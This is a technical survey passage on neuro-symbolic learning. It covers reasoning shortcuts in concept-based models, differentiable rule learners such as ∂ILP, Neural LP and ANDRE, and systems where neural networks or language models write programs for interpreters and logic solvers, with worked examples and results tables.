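Symbols are *identifiable* if every network that fits the data perfectly must have learned the correct grounding. Counting the possible mappings from true symbols to reported ones can establish this, but the count includes only mappings that always report the same symbols for the same true ones. It leaves out networks that divide their probability between several readings.

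Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, derived conditions that also cover such hedging. The main condition is that when two readings lead to different answers, a mixture of them must always give a less certain answer than the more certain of the two gives alone. Probabilistic logic satisfies this condition. When the conditions hold and the count of shortcuts is zero, there are no hedged shortcuts either, and a perfect fit guarantees correct symbols.

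That theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. In 2023, Kaifu Wang and colleagues proved a result for finite data, which the overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues explains. The error rate on symbols is at most proportional to the *k*-th root of the error rate on answers, provided that one network reads each of *k* images separately and the rule gives a different answer for each symbol repeated *k* times. Addition meets the second condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on have different sums, but exclusive-or does not, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same answer.

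The square root appears because an equal pair is certain to reveal a misreading only if the network makes the same mistake on both images. If it misreads a digit with probability ε, that happens with probability about ε². A network with a 1% error rate on sums could therefore have an error rate on the order of 10% on digits.

Many concept bottleneck models learn the final layer as well as the concepts, which creates further ambiguity. Suppose the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data never pair an even first digit with an odd second one. A model could report 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct answer for every training pair (1 if the sum is odd, 0 if it is even), but gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. The learned rule is wrong even though the concepts are sound.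 Bortolotti and colleagues derived conditions for learning both the concepts and the rule correctly, and found that existing methods often fail to meet them in practice, even with several remedies combined.

### Why independent predictions can't express doubt

If the data can't distinguish two groundings, the network should at least be uncertain between them. For two different digits in the exclusive-or task, it should give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. Independent predictions can't do this, for the same reason they couldn't split probability between (1, 2) and (2, 1) in digit addition.

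In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a network with independent outputs on exclusive-or 20 times. The network learned the correct answers in all 20 runs, but in 11 of them it swapped the digits and assigned high confidence to the wrong symbols.

They then trained a network with one output for each of the four digit pairs, using a loss that rewards equal probabilities for all pairs compatible with the label. The network still answered 99.7% of the questions correctly. It identified the digits no more accurately than before, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 55 percentage points to 7.

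A loss that spreads probability can make the learned symbols less accurate when the task has no shortcut. On one such task, a network that predicted the second digit after the first got 88.8% of the symbols right with this loss and 99.9% with the ordinary one.

Van Krieken and colleagues also prove that independent outputs can express doubt over several groundings only when the competing groundings agree on some symbols and leave the others completely free, as when a rule ignores the second image. Faronius and Dos Martires had argued earlier in 2025 that independence is not a problem in typical tasks. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the task Faronius and Dos Martires tested has no shortcuts, so it couldn't have revealed a problem. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a DeepProbLog program can use extra random facts to make symbols dependent, but benchmarks usually don't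 include those facts.

### What the remedies achieve

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested remedies on the 16 even and odd digit pairs. The table shows the F1 score for the digits, out of 100:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for some symbols | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
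| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy was enough. The entropy term, which encourages the network to use all the symbols about equally often, requires almost nothing extra but worked well only when combined with labels.

**Concept labels.** Labelling symbols directly is the most dependable remedy in principle. In the example with four sums, labelling images of one shape would determine how all five shapes are read. But real tasks have many symbols, which are seldom linked so tightly. The driving dataset BDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts and 16,082 training images, so labelling everything takes about 338,000 judgements. There, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 39 to 61 but lowered its action score from 71 to 68. This was partly due to poor annotations, which marked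 many of the concepts needed for left turns as absent when they were present.

A less laborious version is to label only a few examples of each concept. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), these examples serve as prototypes, and the network classifies an image by how close its internal representation is to that of each prototype. This works if images of the same concept form distinct clusters. According to the overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, prototypes, like full concept labels, prevented all shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes, but not on BDD-OIA.

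**Reconstruction.** A second network is trained to redraw the image from the predicted symbol and a description of its style, which requires no labels. This penalizes mappings that give two shapes the same symbol, because the second network can't determine from that symbol which shape to draw. In the table of six readings, it would rule out *t* = 1 to 4, where two shapes share a digit, but not *t* = 5, where all the digits are different. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to street scenes, where the network would first have to separate a pedestrian from the background.

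Training a system on a well-chosen second task can eliminate shortcuts, because the mapping it learns must then satisfy the rules of both tasks. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three systems on three pairs of digits. All three scored zero on identifying the digits when the labels were sums, between 38 and 78 when the labels were products, and 98 or more when they were trained on both.

The choice of examples matters too. For the four sums, adding the product 0 × 6 = 0 leaves only the correct reading. Adding 4 × 6 = 24 instead would also allow *t* = 2, which swaps the 4 and the 6. Each additional task needs its own labels, and a real application may not have a natural second task.

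A method called bears trains an ensemble of networks on the same answers and is designed to make them learn different groundings. Averaging their predictions gives high confidence for symbols where the networks' predictions match and low confidence for the rest. Five to ten networks are usually enough. The method needs no concept labels and shows which symbols a person should label first, but it doesn't remove the shortcut. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) gets a similar effect from a single network that fills in the symbols step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones.

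For a new task, it makes sense to start with the architecture, because processing each object separately requires no labels and can eliminate shortcuts completely. If counting the shortcuts shows that some remain, it is worth trying a second task before labelling a lot of data. An ensemble can then identify which symbols are still uncertain, so that labelling can focus on them.

### Symbols from pretrained models

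A vision-language model has already been trained on huge numbers of captioned images, so it could supply the symbols without manual labels. If nobody trains it further on the task's answers, nothing in its training rewards calling a pedestrian a red light. Its mistakes are then ordinary recognition errors, some of which will show up as wrong answers.

Those errors still matter. The overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues cites 2025 studies by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues in which such models failed to recognize some basic visual concepts. Marra and colleagues also warn that concept bottlenecks built from pretrained models can inherit those models' misunderstandings. In *Concept-RuleNet*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue that the vocabulary itself can be a problem, because existing methods derive their symbols only from class names, which leaves the symbols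 weakly connected to the images. Their system first collects visual concepts from training images, and a separate model later checks how clearly each symbol is present.

A network trained on final answers can learn the wrong symbols and still answer correctly. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares networks trained through Scallop with pretrained models that are only prompted for the symbols. On a task of identifying plants from their leaves, the trained network gave more correct answers, but human judges mostly disagreed with the symbols it reported. The paper calls this "symbol hallucination" and attributes most of the trained network's advantage to it. The term also covers cases where a flawed program gives the right answer only when it receives wrong symbols.

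The overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues cites this result as evidence that prompted language models hallucinate symbols, but the paper that reported it applies the term to the trained networks. The CLIP-based network in rsbench is more direct evidence that pretraining doesn't prevent the problem. It was trained on final answers and scored 0.99 on the patterns of coloured shapes but only 0.32 on the symbols, although the symbol score is uncertain because extracting the symbols is noisy.

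Language models can also reach right answers by skipping steps. Jiang and Bansal showed in 2019 that models trained on questions requiring two facts often matched keywords instead of combining the facts. For example, a model asked in which city of the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born can pick Bloemfontein from the place name without identifying Tolkien. This is a looser kind of shortcut, because there is no fixed rule that determines which alternative groundings to count. It is not yet known whether foundation models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and answering that would require extending the existing theory.

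## Learning logical rules by gradient descent

Rule learners find rules from examples, whereas DeepProbLog needed a person to write the addition rule. The classic form of this task is *inductive logic programming* (ILP), in which the learner receives background facts and positive and negative examples of a relation. It must find if-then rules that, together with the facts, entail every positive example and none of the negative ones.

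Traditional learners search through possible rules, while gradient-based learners assign adjustable weights to the possible rules and train them like the weights of a neural network. This helps with wrong labels and uncertain inputs, but converting the trained weights back into rules can introduce errors.

### The grandparent task

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, use a family of nine people, *a* to *i*, as one of their test tasks. The background consists of eight facts, where `mother(i, a)` means that *i* is the mother of *a*:

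- `mother(i, a)`, `mother(c, f)`, `mother(c, g)`, `mother(f, h)`
- `father(a, b)`, `father(a, c)`, `father(b, d)`, `father(b, e)`

Seven pairs are positive examples of "grandparent": (*i*, *b*), (*i*, *c*), (*a*, *d*), (*a*, *e*), (*a*, *f*), (*a*, *g*) and (*c*, *h*). The other 74 ordered pairs are negative.

The rule `grandparent(X, Y) if father(X, Z) and father(Z, Y)` entails (*a*, *d*) and (*a*, *e*) but misses the other five. One solution has four rules, one for each combination of mother and father. A neater one introduces a relation that the facts don't mention:

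`grandparent(X, Y) if parent(X, Z) and parent(Z, Y)`
`parent(X, Y) if father(X, Y)`
`parent(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)`

Inventing "parent" is an example of *predicate invention*, though a learner would give the predicate a meaningless name such as `pred1`. Both solutions are correct for any family, so both are exact hypotheses.

### Differentiable inductive logic programming

Evans and Grefenstette's system, ∂ILP, works in five steps:

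1. **Generate candidate rules.** The user supplies templates, which state how many extra variables (such as Z) a rule may have and whether its conditions may use learned relations. ∂ILP lists every rule that fits, always with two conditions. In one small example, two templates produce 8 and 58 candidates.
2. **Assign weights.** Two rules define each learned relation, so ∂ILP gives a weight to every possible pair, here 8 × 58 = 464. A softmax turns the weights into probabilities.
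3. **Chain forward.** Known facts start with the value 1 and all other statements with 0. At each step, ∂ILP applies every pair of rules and averages the conclusions, weighted by probability. Within a rule, it multiplies the values of the two conditions. If several people could be Z, it takes the largest product.
4. **Compute the loss.** ∂ILP compares the final values with the labels and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.
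5. **Read off the program.** It keeps every rule with a probability above 0.1.

Suppose the correct pair of rules for "parent" has a probability of 0.6, the other pairs derive nothing relevant, and the grandparent rule already has a probability of 1. After one step, `parent(a, c)` and `parent(c, f)` both have the value 0.6. After two steps, `grandparent(a, f)` has the value 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This is a positive example, so its loss is −ln 0.36 ≈ 1.02, and training raises the weight of the correct pair.

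A third step would raise the value to 0.81 without new evidence, because ∂ILP derives the same conclusions again and combines the old value *x* with the new value *y* as *x* + *y* − *xy*. Its values are therefore not the exact probabilities that weighted model counting would give.

Training often fails on harder tasks. Evans and Grefenstette trained ∂ILP 200 times on each of 20 tasks, starting from random weights. It found a correct solution in 96.5% of runs for "grandparent", 70% for "uncle", and only 10% for "divisible by 3". They suggest training it about 100 times and keeping the run with the lowest training loss. At a success rate of 10%, the chance that all 100 runs fail is about 3 in 100,000.

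The successful runs generalized very well. ∂ILP learned "divisible by 3" from the numbers 0 to 6, and the resulting program is also correct for every larger number. Its rules may contain only variables, so it can't memorize that 3 and 6 are positive examples. A rule that meets this restriction can still be wrong, however.

### Wrong labels, images and memory

Under the strict definition of ILP, a single wrong label rules out the correct program. ∂ILP can tolerate some wrong labels because it only minimizes a loss. Evans and Grefenstette tested this on six tasks by swapping some of the positive and negative examples. With 10% of the labels wrong, the mean squared error on test data was at most 0.005 on five tasks and 0.065 on the sixth. With 20% wrong, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171.

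They also connected ∂ILP to a pretrained digit classifier. The combined system learned to tell from pairs of images whether the first digit was smaller than the second, and many runs still succeeded when 70% of the possible digit pairs were missing from training.

In another experiment, the system learned part of the digit reading together with the rules and found reasoning shortcuts. For "predecessor", it read every digit *n* as 9 − *n* and then used the successor relation it already had.

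A newer system, NeurRL, does not need labelled symbols. It sorts pieces of a raw sequence into clusters and learns rules about the clusters. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) reports accuracy comparable to that of other rule-based models, but leaves handwritten digits for future work.

Memory is the main limit on ∂ILP. Most of it is used to store roughly 3 · *n* · *C* · *K* numbers, where *C* is the number of objects, *n* the number of possible facts and *K* the number of rule pairs. Since *n* grows with the square of *C*, memory grows with the cube of *C*. The small example with 464 pairs needs about 280,000 numbers in total for 4 objects. For 100 objects it would need 2.8 billion, or about 11 gigabytes at four bytes each.

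For the same reason, ∂ILP allows predicates with at most two arguments. With 100 objects, a two-argument predicate has 10,000 possible facts, while a three-argument predicate has a million. The user must also choose suitable templates. Evans and Grefenstette call this requirement the "key weakness" of existing ILP systems, including their own. They tried searching through templates automatically, but this required a large cluster of machines.

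### Provers, matrices and networks

Other gradient-based learners differ in how they derive an answer and in whether they output rules:

| Learner | How it derives an answer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ∂ILP | Applies weighted rules forward from the facts | Predictions and a logic program |
| Neural theorem provers | Work backward from a query and allow approximate matches | Predictions and rules |
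| Neural LP, DRUM | Multiply matrices that represent relations | Predictions and rules ranked by confidence |
| Neural Logic Machines | Pass truth values through small networks | Predictions only |

In *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2017), Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel presented **neural theorem provers**, which represent each symbol as a vector. Different symbols can partially match if their vectors are close, so a rule about "grandpa" could help answer a query about "grandfather". The user supplies rule templates with blanks for the predicates, and gradient descent learns a vector for each blank. The provers outperformed ComplEx, a neural method for predicting missing facts, on three of four knowledge bases.

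Neural theorem provers scale badly because they try every rule on every goal, and then every rule again on each condition of those rules. With 1,000 rules, two levels of this produce at least a million combinations. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) replaces the fixed list of rules with a trained module that generates a few rules for each goal.

**Neural LP**, from *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017), represents each relation as a matrix with a row and a column for every person. In the "father" matrix, an entry is 1 if the row's person is the father of the column's person, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the "father" matrix by the "mother" matrix links each man to his daughters' children. Neural LP learns how much weight to give each relation at each step. For the grandparent task, the four combinations of "father"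 and "mother" should count equally. Weights of 0.5 for each relation at both steps achieve this by giving each combination a weight of 0.25.

But suppose the relation holds only for father–father and mother–mother. Any weights that include both combinations also include father–mother and mother–father, which are wrong. *DRUM* (2019) identifies this limit and reports that, for each of the relations "wife" and "son", two of Neural LP's three top-ranked rules were wrong. One stated that a person's brother is also that person's son. The DRUM system reduces the problem by adding up several chains, each with its own weights. *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2023) points out that both systems also depart from the standard ILP task because they train only on positive examples.

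Neural Logic Machines apply the same small networks to every object, pair or triple, so they can generalize to larger inputs than those in training. However, the learned procedure remains in the networks' weights, and the method provides no way to extract a readable rule.

### When the strongest rule is wrong

Suppose a learner may use only one rule to define "parent", and must choose between "X is the father of Y" and "X is the mother of Y". Half the positive examples are fathers and half are mothers. If the learner gives the father rule a weight of *w* and the mother rule 1 − *w*, the average loss on the positive examples is

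*L* = −½ ln *w* − ½ ln(1 − *w*)

This is lowest at *w* = ½, so gradient descent settles on an equal mixture:

| Rule used | Score for a father | Score for a mother | Score for an unrelated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Father rule only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mother rule only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, the mixture classifies every example correctly. Rounded to either rule, it misclassifies half the positive examples. More training doesn't help, because moving towards either rule increases the loss.

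Keeping both rules would solve the problem here, but only because both are correct. A low threshold can also admit wrong rules, and the right threshold varies by system. For *RuDaS* (2019), a set of tests for rule learners, the researchers tuned the threshold for each learner and chose 0.6 for Neural LP and 0, which accepts every rule, for the neural theorem prover.

*Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022) describes a more careful procedure, which extracts rules at many thresholds and then checks each one against the data. If a rule's conditions hold in 100 cases and its conclusion is a known fact in 80 of them, its precision is 0.8. The rule may still be correct, because the other 20 conclusions may be true but missing from the data.

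Some trained models don't correspond to any set of ordinary rules. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a DRUM model that diagnoses flu in anyone who has had contact with at least two flu patients. Each such contact adds 1 to the score, and the threshold is 1.5. A standard Datalog rule can check for at least one such contact but can't count contacts. An extension of Datalog can express the condition by requiring that the two patients be different, but extracting all the necessary rules can take too long in practice.

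Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, measured what share of the facts predicted by Neural LP could also be derived from its extracted rules, using the same threshold for both. On benchmarks based on two large collections of facts, FB15K and NELL-995, the rules often derived less than 3% of the predicted facts. On a third, WN18RR, they typically derived 5% to 30%. For DRUM, Wang and colleagues found that the rules derived less than 7%.

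These gaps are so large because many weak rules can add up to a confident prediction. In the Neural LP models, a rule's confidence was the product of seven weights. If each weight is 0.5, the product is about 0.008. A hundred such rules could together exceed a threshold of 0.5, though none alone would exceed even 0.01.

Both research groups solve this by replacing sums with maximums, so that at least one rule must exceed the threshold by itself. The extracted rules then give exactly the same predictions as the model. The change had little effect on Neural LP's accuracy, but it lowered the F1 score of the most restricted version of DRUM by 6 to 14 points on the four WN18RR datasets. The extracted rules can still be false, since the model itself can be wrong.

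### Rules for knowledge graphs

A *knowledge graph* is a large collection of facts that link pairs of things, such as `capital_of(Paris, France)`. Many facts are missing, and learned rules can help fill them in. Two recent learners for this task are DFORL and NCRL:

- **DFORL** collects the facts within a limited number of links of an object and turns them into a list of truth values. A network then learns which combinations of facts imply the target relation.
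- **NCRL** samples paths between two connected objects and learns to combine the relations along each path into one. For example, "mother" followed by "mother" becomes "grandmother".

Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025) report in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence: A Task-Directed Survey in the Black-Box Models Era* that NCRL does better on WN18RR, a benchmark of links between words. They attribute this mainly to the lack of inverse relations in the test set. If a graph contains both "is a kind of" and "has the kind", a learner can answer many questions by reversing a known fact. Without such pairs, it has to infer more from the meanings of the relations, which NCRL represents as vectors.

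Comparisons on WN18RR are unreliable, though. Delvecchio and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies between papers that used the same neural models as baselines, so a new learner can appear better or worse depending on which baseline results its developers use. Tena Cucala and colleagues also found that many of the missing facts in their own benchmarks, including those based on WN18RR, connect objects more than three links apart, but their models could learn only rules with up to three links.

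### Learners from 2025 and 2026

*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that needs no rule templates. For each possible condition, ANDRE learns the probabilities that the rule includes the condition, includes its negation, or leaves both out. Nine possible conditions allow 3⁹ = 19,683 versions of a rule, which ANDRE represents with only 27 weights. To compute "and", it uses a smooth approximation to the minimum instead of a product, because the product of many uncertain values quickly approaches zero.

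One penalty in the loss pushes ANDRE to make a definite choice for each condition. Even with this penalty, a learner with only one rule would have to drop either fathers or mothers in the "parent" example, so ANDRE trains with different numbers of rules and keeps the most accurate result. For "grandparent", it found the four correct rules.

Sharifi and colleagues compared ANDRE and DFORL on ten standard ILP tasks, and both solved all ten. On artificial data with uncertain inputs and wrong labels, ANDRE's average accuracy was 71% to 75%, compared with 48% to 61% for DFORL. But ANDRE recovered only 9 of the 14 true rules, and the researchers note that borderline cases can depend on the extraction threshold. Delvecchio and colleagues consider artificial tasks unsuitable for comparing methods in general, because researchers often tailor these tasks to their own system.

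Accurate predictions don't show that a learner has found good rules, because a weighted vote over many rules can predict well even if no single rule is correct. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) tested four published learners on tables of data. Their average F1 scores ranged from 57.89 to 67.00 out of 100, while a linear model that only assigned weights to rules, without searching for good ones, scored 72.24. The learners had still found something useful, since their rules beat random rules of the same size by 5 to 14 points when both sets received newly fitted weights.

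### Gradient descent or symbolic search

Evans and Grefenstette compared ∂ILP with Metagol, a symbolic learner, and gave each system 24 hours per task. ∂ILP solved all 20 tasks in at least some runs, while Metagol solved 17. In the other three, Metagol looped forever because a recursive rule met a cycle in the data. But Metagol can solve problems that are too large for ∂ILP or that need predicates with three arguments. The researchers caution that the comparison isn't exact because the two systems require different templates.

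Popper, a newer symbolic learner, proposes a program, tests it on the examples and uses each failure to narrow the search. If a program entails a negative example, every more general program will too, so Popper can skip them all. Sharifi and colleagues describe Popper and Metagol as sensitive to wrong labels. But their comparison on the standard tasks includes only gradient-based learners, so it doesn't show whether ANDRE is more accurate or faster than Popper. They report that ANDRE is significantly faster than DFORL.

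Symbolic learners are sensitive to noise when they require rules to fit the data perfectly, but they can relax that requirement. Evans and Grefenstette cite nFOIL, a 2005 system that combines rule search with a simple probabilistic classifier and can learn from noisy data. Unlike ∂ILP, nFOIL can't learn recursive rules.

The size of the search remains a problem for symbolic learners such as ILASP and FastLAS, which learn answer set programs. Rader and Russo criticize neuro-symbolic systems that use such programs for relying on hand-written background knowledge, needing heavy restrictions on the search and frequently timing out.

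Symbolic search is the natural first choice for a small set of clean symbolic examples, because any program it returns under the strict definition fits every example. Gradient descent is more attractive when the labels are noisy or a network supplies uncertain inputs. Even then, the rule search can remain symbolic, as in MetaAbd, an extension of abductive learning that trains a network while a symbolic learner searches for the rules. A language model can also propose candidate rules. After gradient training, it is essential to test the extracted program on the examples, because the weighted model can be accurate even when rounding its weights produces an incorrect program.

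## Networks that write programs for interpreters and solvers

Unlike rule learners, which look for one rule that fits many examples, these systems use neural networks to translate a single question into a formal program. An interpreter or solver then runs the program. It counts, compares and deduces exactly, so most errors come from the neural networks, which have to recognize what is in the image or text and write the right program.

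### One question about a picture

CLEVR is a dataset of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions about them. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, trace a question about a scene with four objects: does the red object to the left of the green cube have the same shape as the purple matte one? Their system answers it in three steps:

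1. **Find the objects.** A detector draws a box around each object, and a network turns each box into a list of numbers.
2. **Write the program.** A second network translates the question into nested operations from a small hand-designed language. In simplified notation, the program is `same_shape(filter(red, left_of(filter(green cube))), filter(purple matte))`.
3. **Run the program.** Each operation receives a probability for every object and passes new probabilities to the next.

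To judge whether an object is a cube, the system maps the object's numbers to a point in a "shape" space and measures how similar that point is to a learned point for "cube". The probability that the object is a cube is σ((similarity − γ)/τ), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and γ and τ are constants. The system judges colours and materials the same way.

Suppose the other three objects are a red sphere, a purple matte cube and a second red cube. With invented probabilities, the program runs like this:

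| Operation | Green cube | Red sphere | Purple cube | Red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter: green cube | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Left of that object | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Filter: red | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Filter: purple matte | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Filtering takes the smaller of two probabilities, as Gödel's fuzzy AND does. "Left of" needs a single reference object, so the system first rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the green cube almost all the weight. The last operation compares the red sphere with the purple cube. If the network gives a probability of 0.02 that they have the same shape, the answer is "no" with probability 0.98.

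### Learning the words from the answers

The training data contain images, questions and answers, but no programs and no labels for colour or shape. Because every operation is smooth, gradients can pass through the program to the vision network. The choice of program is discrete, so Mao and colleagues train the translator with REINFORCE, rewarding it when the answer is right. Later in training, they list every valid program for a question and keep those that give the right answer.

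Some of those programs are wrong but still give the right answer, since "the red object left of the sphere" and "the red object left of the cube" may pick out the same object in one scene. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, except that the error is in the program instead of the symbols. The training loss gives more weight to programs that the translator already finds probable, and a wrong program becomes less probable whenever it fails in another scene. The translator recovered the right program for over 99.9% of questions, but joint training did not converge unless it progressed from simple questions to complex ones.

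With a tenth of the training images, the system answered 98.9% of questions correctly, compared with 68.4% for the best alternative in that test, a version of the neural network MAC that also received the outlines of the objects. With all the images, both scored about 99%, so the main benefit was needing less data. The system also coped with more objects and longer questions than it had seen in training, scoring 98.8% where the best competitor scored 91.9%. (Its translator had already trained on the full range of questions, so this mostly tested the vision and the execution.)

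The designers still wrote the operations, listed the words that name concepts, and trained the detector on 4,000 generated images with the objects' bounding boxes already marked. On real photographs, the system only matched ordinary neural baselines.

### When the answer depends on physics

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to 20,000 short synthetic videos of colliding objects. The questions cover what happened, why it happened, what will happen after the video ends, and what would have happened without a certain object.

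Their system, NS-DR, adds a neural network that predicts how the objects move. To answer "what if the grey object were missing?", this network simulates the scene without it, and a Python program looks for collisions in the simulated motion. Except for descriptive questions, each question has two to four options. The table gives the share of single options judged correctly and the share of questions with every option right:

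| Question type | NS-DR, options | NS-DR, whole questions | Best neural baseline, whole questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | n/a | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Explanatory | 87.6% | 79.6% | 23.7% |
| Predictive | 82.9% | 68.7% | 48.9% |
| Counterfactual | 74.1% | 42.2% | 25.1% |

Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Predictive questions have two options, and squaring the single-option accuracy of 0.829 gives 0.687, the score for whole questions. But single-option accuracy also falls, and the program executor is equally exact for all four question types. Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to the motion predictor, whose simulated paths become less accurate over longer periods.

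NS-DR also needed labelled object outlines and 1,000 example programs. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2021) points out that its executor is not differentiable, so wrong answers can't directly improve the vision network. A later system, DCL, trains its concepts by running the programs end to end. *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (2021) reports that DCL's largest improvements over NS-DR were on the predictive and counterfactual questions.

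### Language models as programmers

The Concept Learner had to learn its programming language from scratch, but a language model trained on a lot of code can start from a few examples. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which gives GPT-3 example instructions with matching programs and has it write a program for a new instruction. The program calls existing vision models, so the task requires no further training. VisProg could answer questions about images, compare pairs of images, tag objects and edit pictures.

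Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, let the language model write ordinary Python. They gave OpenAI's Codex a list of available functions, with descriptions and examples but not the code behind them. One question asks how many muffins each child can have if they share fairly. The program amounts to three lines:

```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids = image.find("kid")
answer = len(muffins) // len(kids)
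```

The detector finds eight muffins and two children, and Python returns 4. Anyone can inspect the intermediate results, which is an advantage over a network that only outputs "4". But if the detector missed one muffin, Python would compute 7 // 2 = 3 with no sign that the count was wrong.

On GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, ViperGPT scored 48.1%, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, one of the vision models it calls. The best model trained on GQA scored 72.1%. At locating an object from a description, ViperGPT scored 72.0%, compared with 58.6% for the best competitor without task training and 94.0% for a model trained on the task. Writing programs thus improved the results from existing vision models, but models trained on the task were still more accurate.

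One remedy is to train such a system on the task. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) does this within VisProg, starting with programs that call a vision model once and working up to four calls. Such systems are also limited by their fixed list of functions. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) describes newer systems, such as PyVision, in which the model writes its own Python tools for each question. Thyme, which *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) groups with VisProg and ViperGPT, lets the model crop, rotate and adjust an image as it reasons.

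### From sentences to logic

The same division of labour works for text. Consider a short puzzle: "Only chess players own a chess clock. Every chess player knows Leo. Mia owns a chess clock. Does Mia know Leo?" In first-order logic, where ∀x means "for every x" and → means "implies", a language model could write:

1. ∀x (OwnsClock(x) → PlaysChess(x))
2. ∀x (PlaysChess(x) → Knows(x, leo))
3. OwnsClock(mia)
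4. Question: Knows(mia, leo)

A typical prover assumes that the statement it is testing is false and looks for a contradiction. Here it assumes that Mia doesn't know Leo. Lines 3 and 1 give PlaysChess(mia), and line 2 then gives Knows(mia, leo), which contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes. If this attempt had failed, the prover would have tried to prove that Mia does *not* know Leo. If neither statement followed from the premises, the answer would be "unknown".

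Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, use the language model only to translate problems into formulas and leave the reasoning to an external program such as Prover9 or Z3 (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*). Logic-LM also returns the solver's error messages to the model so that it can correct its formulas. Belle and Marcus mention an earlier system, from 2017, that translated combinatorial problems from English and solved them with logic programming.

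Program-aided prompting, or PAL, has the model write Python code instead of logic, while SatLM has it write constraints for a solver. Suppose a pen and a notebook cost 11 dollars together, and the notebook costs 10 dollars more than the pen. A Python program has to contain the method for calculating the pen's price, (11 − 10)/2. For a constraint solver, the model only has to restate the problem as *p* + *n* = 11 and *n* = *p* + 10, and the solver finds that the pen costs 50 cents. Restating a problem is often easier than working out a method, but it requires a solver that can handle that type of constraint.

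Planning works similarly. PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, describes each action by its preconditions and effects. For example, "carry box B from room 1 to room 2" requires the robot and the box to be in room 1, and leaves both in room 2. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. In LLM+P, a 2023 system, a person supplies the action descriptions and the language model translates each new task into PDDL. Belle and Marcus also cite work in which language models help build the symbolic description of the world. This saves labour, but if the model leaves out the precondition that the door must be open, the planner may return a plan that is valid under that description but sends the robot into a closed door.

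### Three ways to get the translation wrong

| Error | Example | What the solver returns |
|---|---|---|
| The output doesn't parse | A missing bracket | An error message |
| The output misstates the problem | "Only chess players own a clock" becomes "every chess player owns a clock" | A correct answer to a different problem |
| A common-sense premise is missing | The text calls Mia a grandmaster, but no rule states that grandmasters play chess | Usually "unknown" |

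**Output that doesn't parse** can be very common at first, but it is the easiest kind of error to repair because the solver reports it. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translated logic problems into the language of the proof assistant Lean, which initially accepted 58.0% of the translations. After several rounds in which the model received Lean's error messages, Lean accepted 99.6%. Finding the proofs was harder, with the success rate rising from 42.3% to 76.4%.

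**Output that misstates the problem.** The 99.6% figure is the share of translations that Lean accepts, whether or not they match the text. Suppose the model reverses the implication in the first line of the chess puzzle and writes ∀x (PlaysChess(x) → OwnsClock(x)). The prover can no longer show that Mia plays chess, so it returns "unknown". If the question were instead whether Tom, who plays chess, owns a clock, the prover would return "yes" with a valid proof, although the text doesn't settle this.

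A better solver would not help, because soundness guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the formulas. If a second puzzle did state that every chess player owns a clock, its correct translation would be identical to the faulty translation of the first. The solver would have to return the same answer to both, even though the right answer about Tom's clock is "unknown" in the first puzzle and "yes" in the second.

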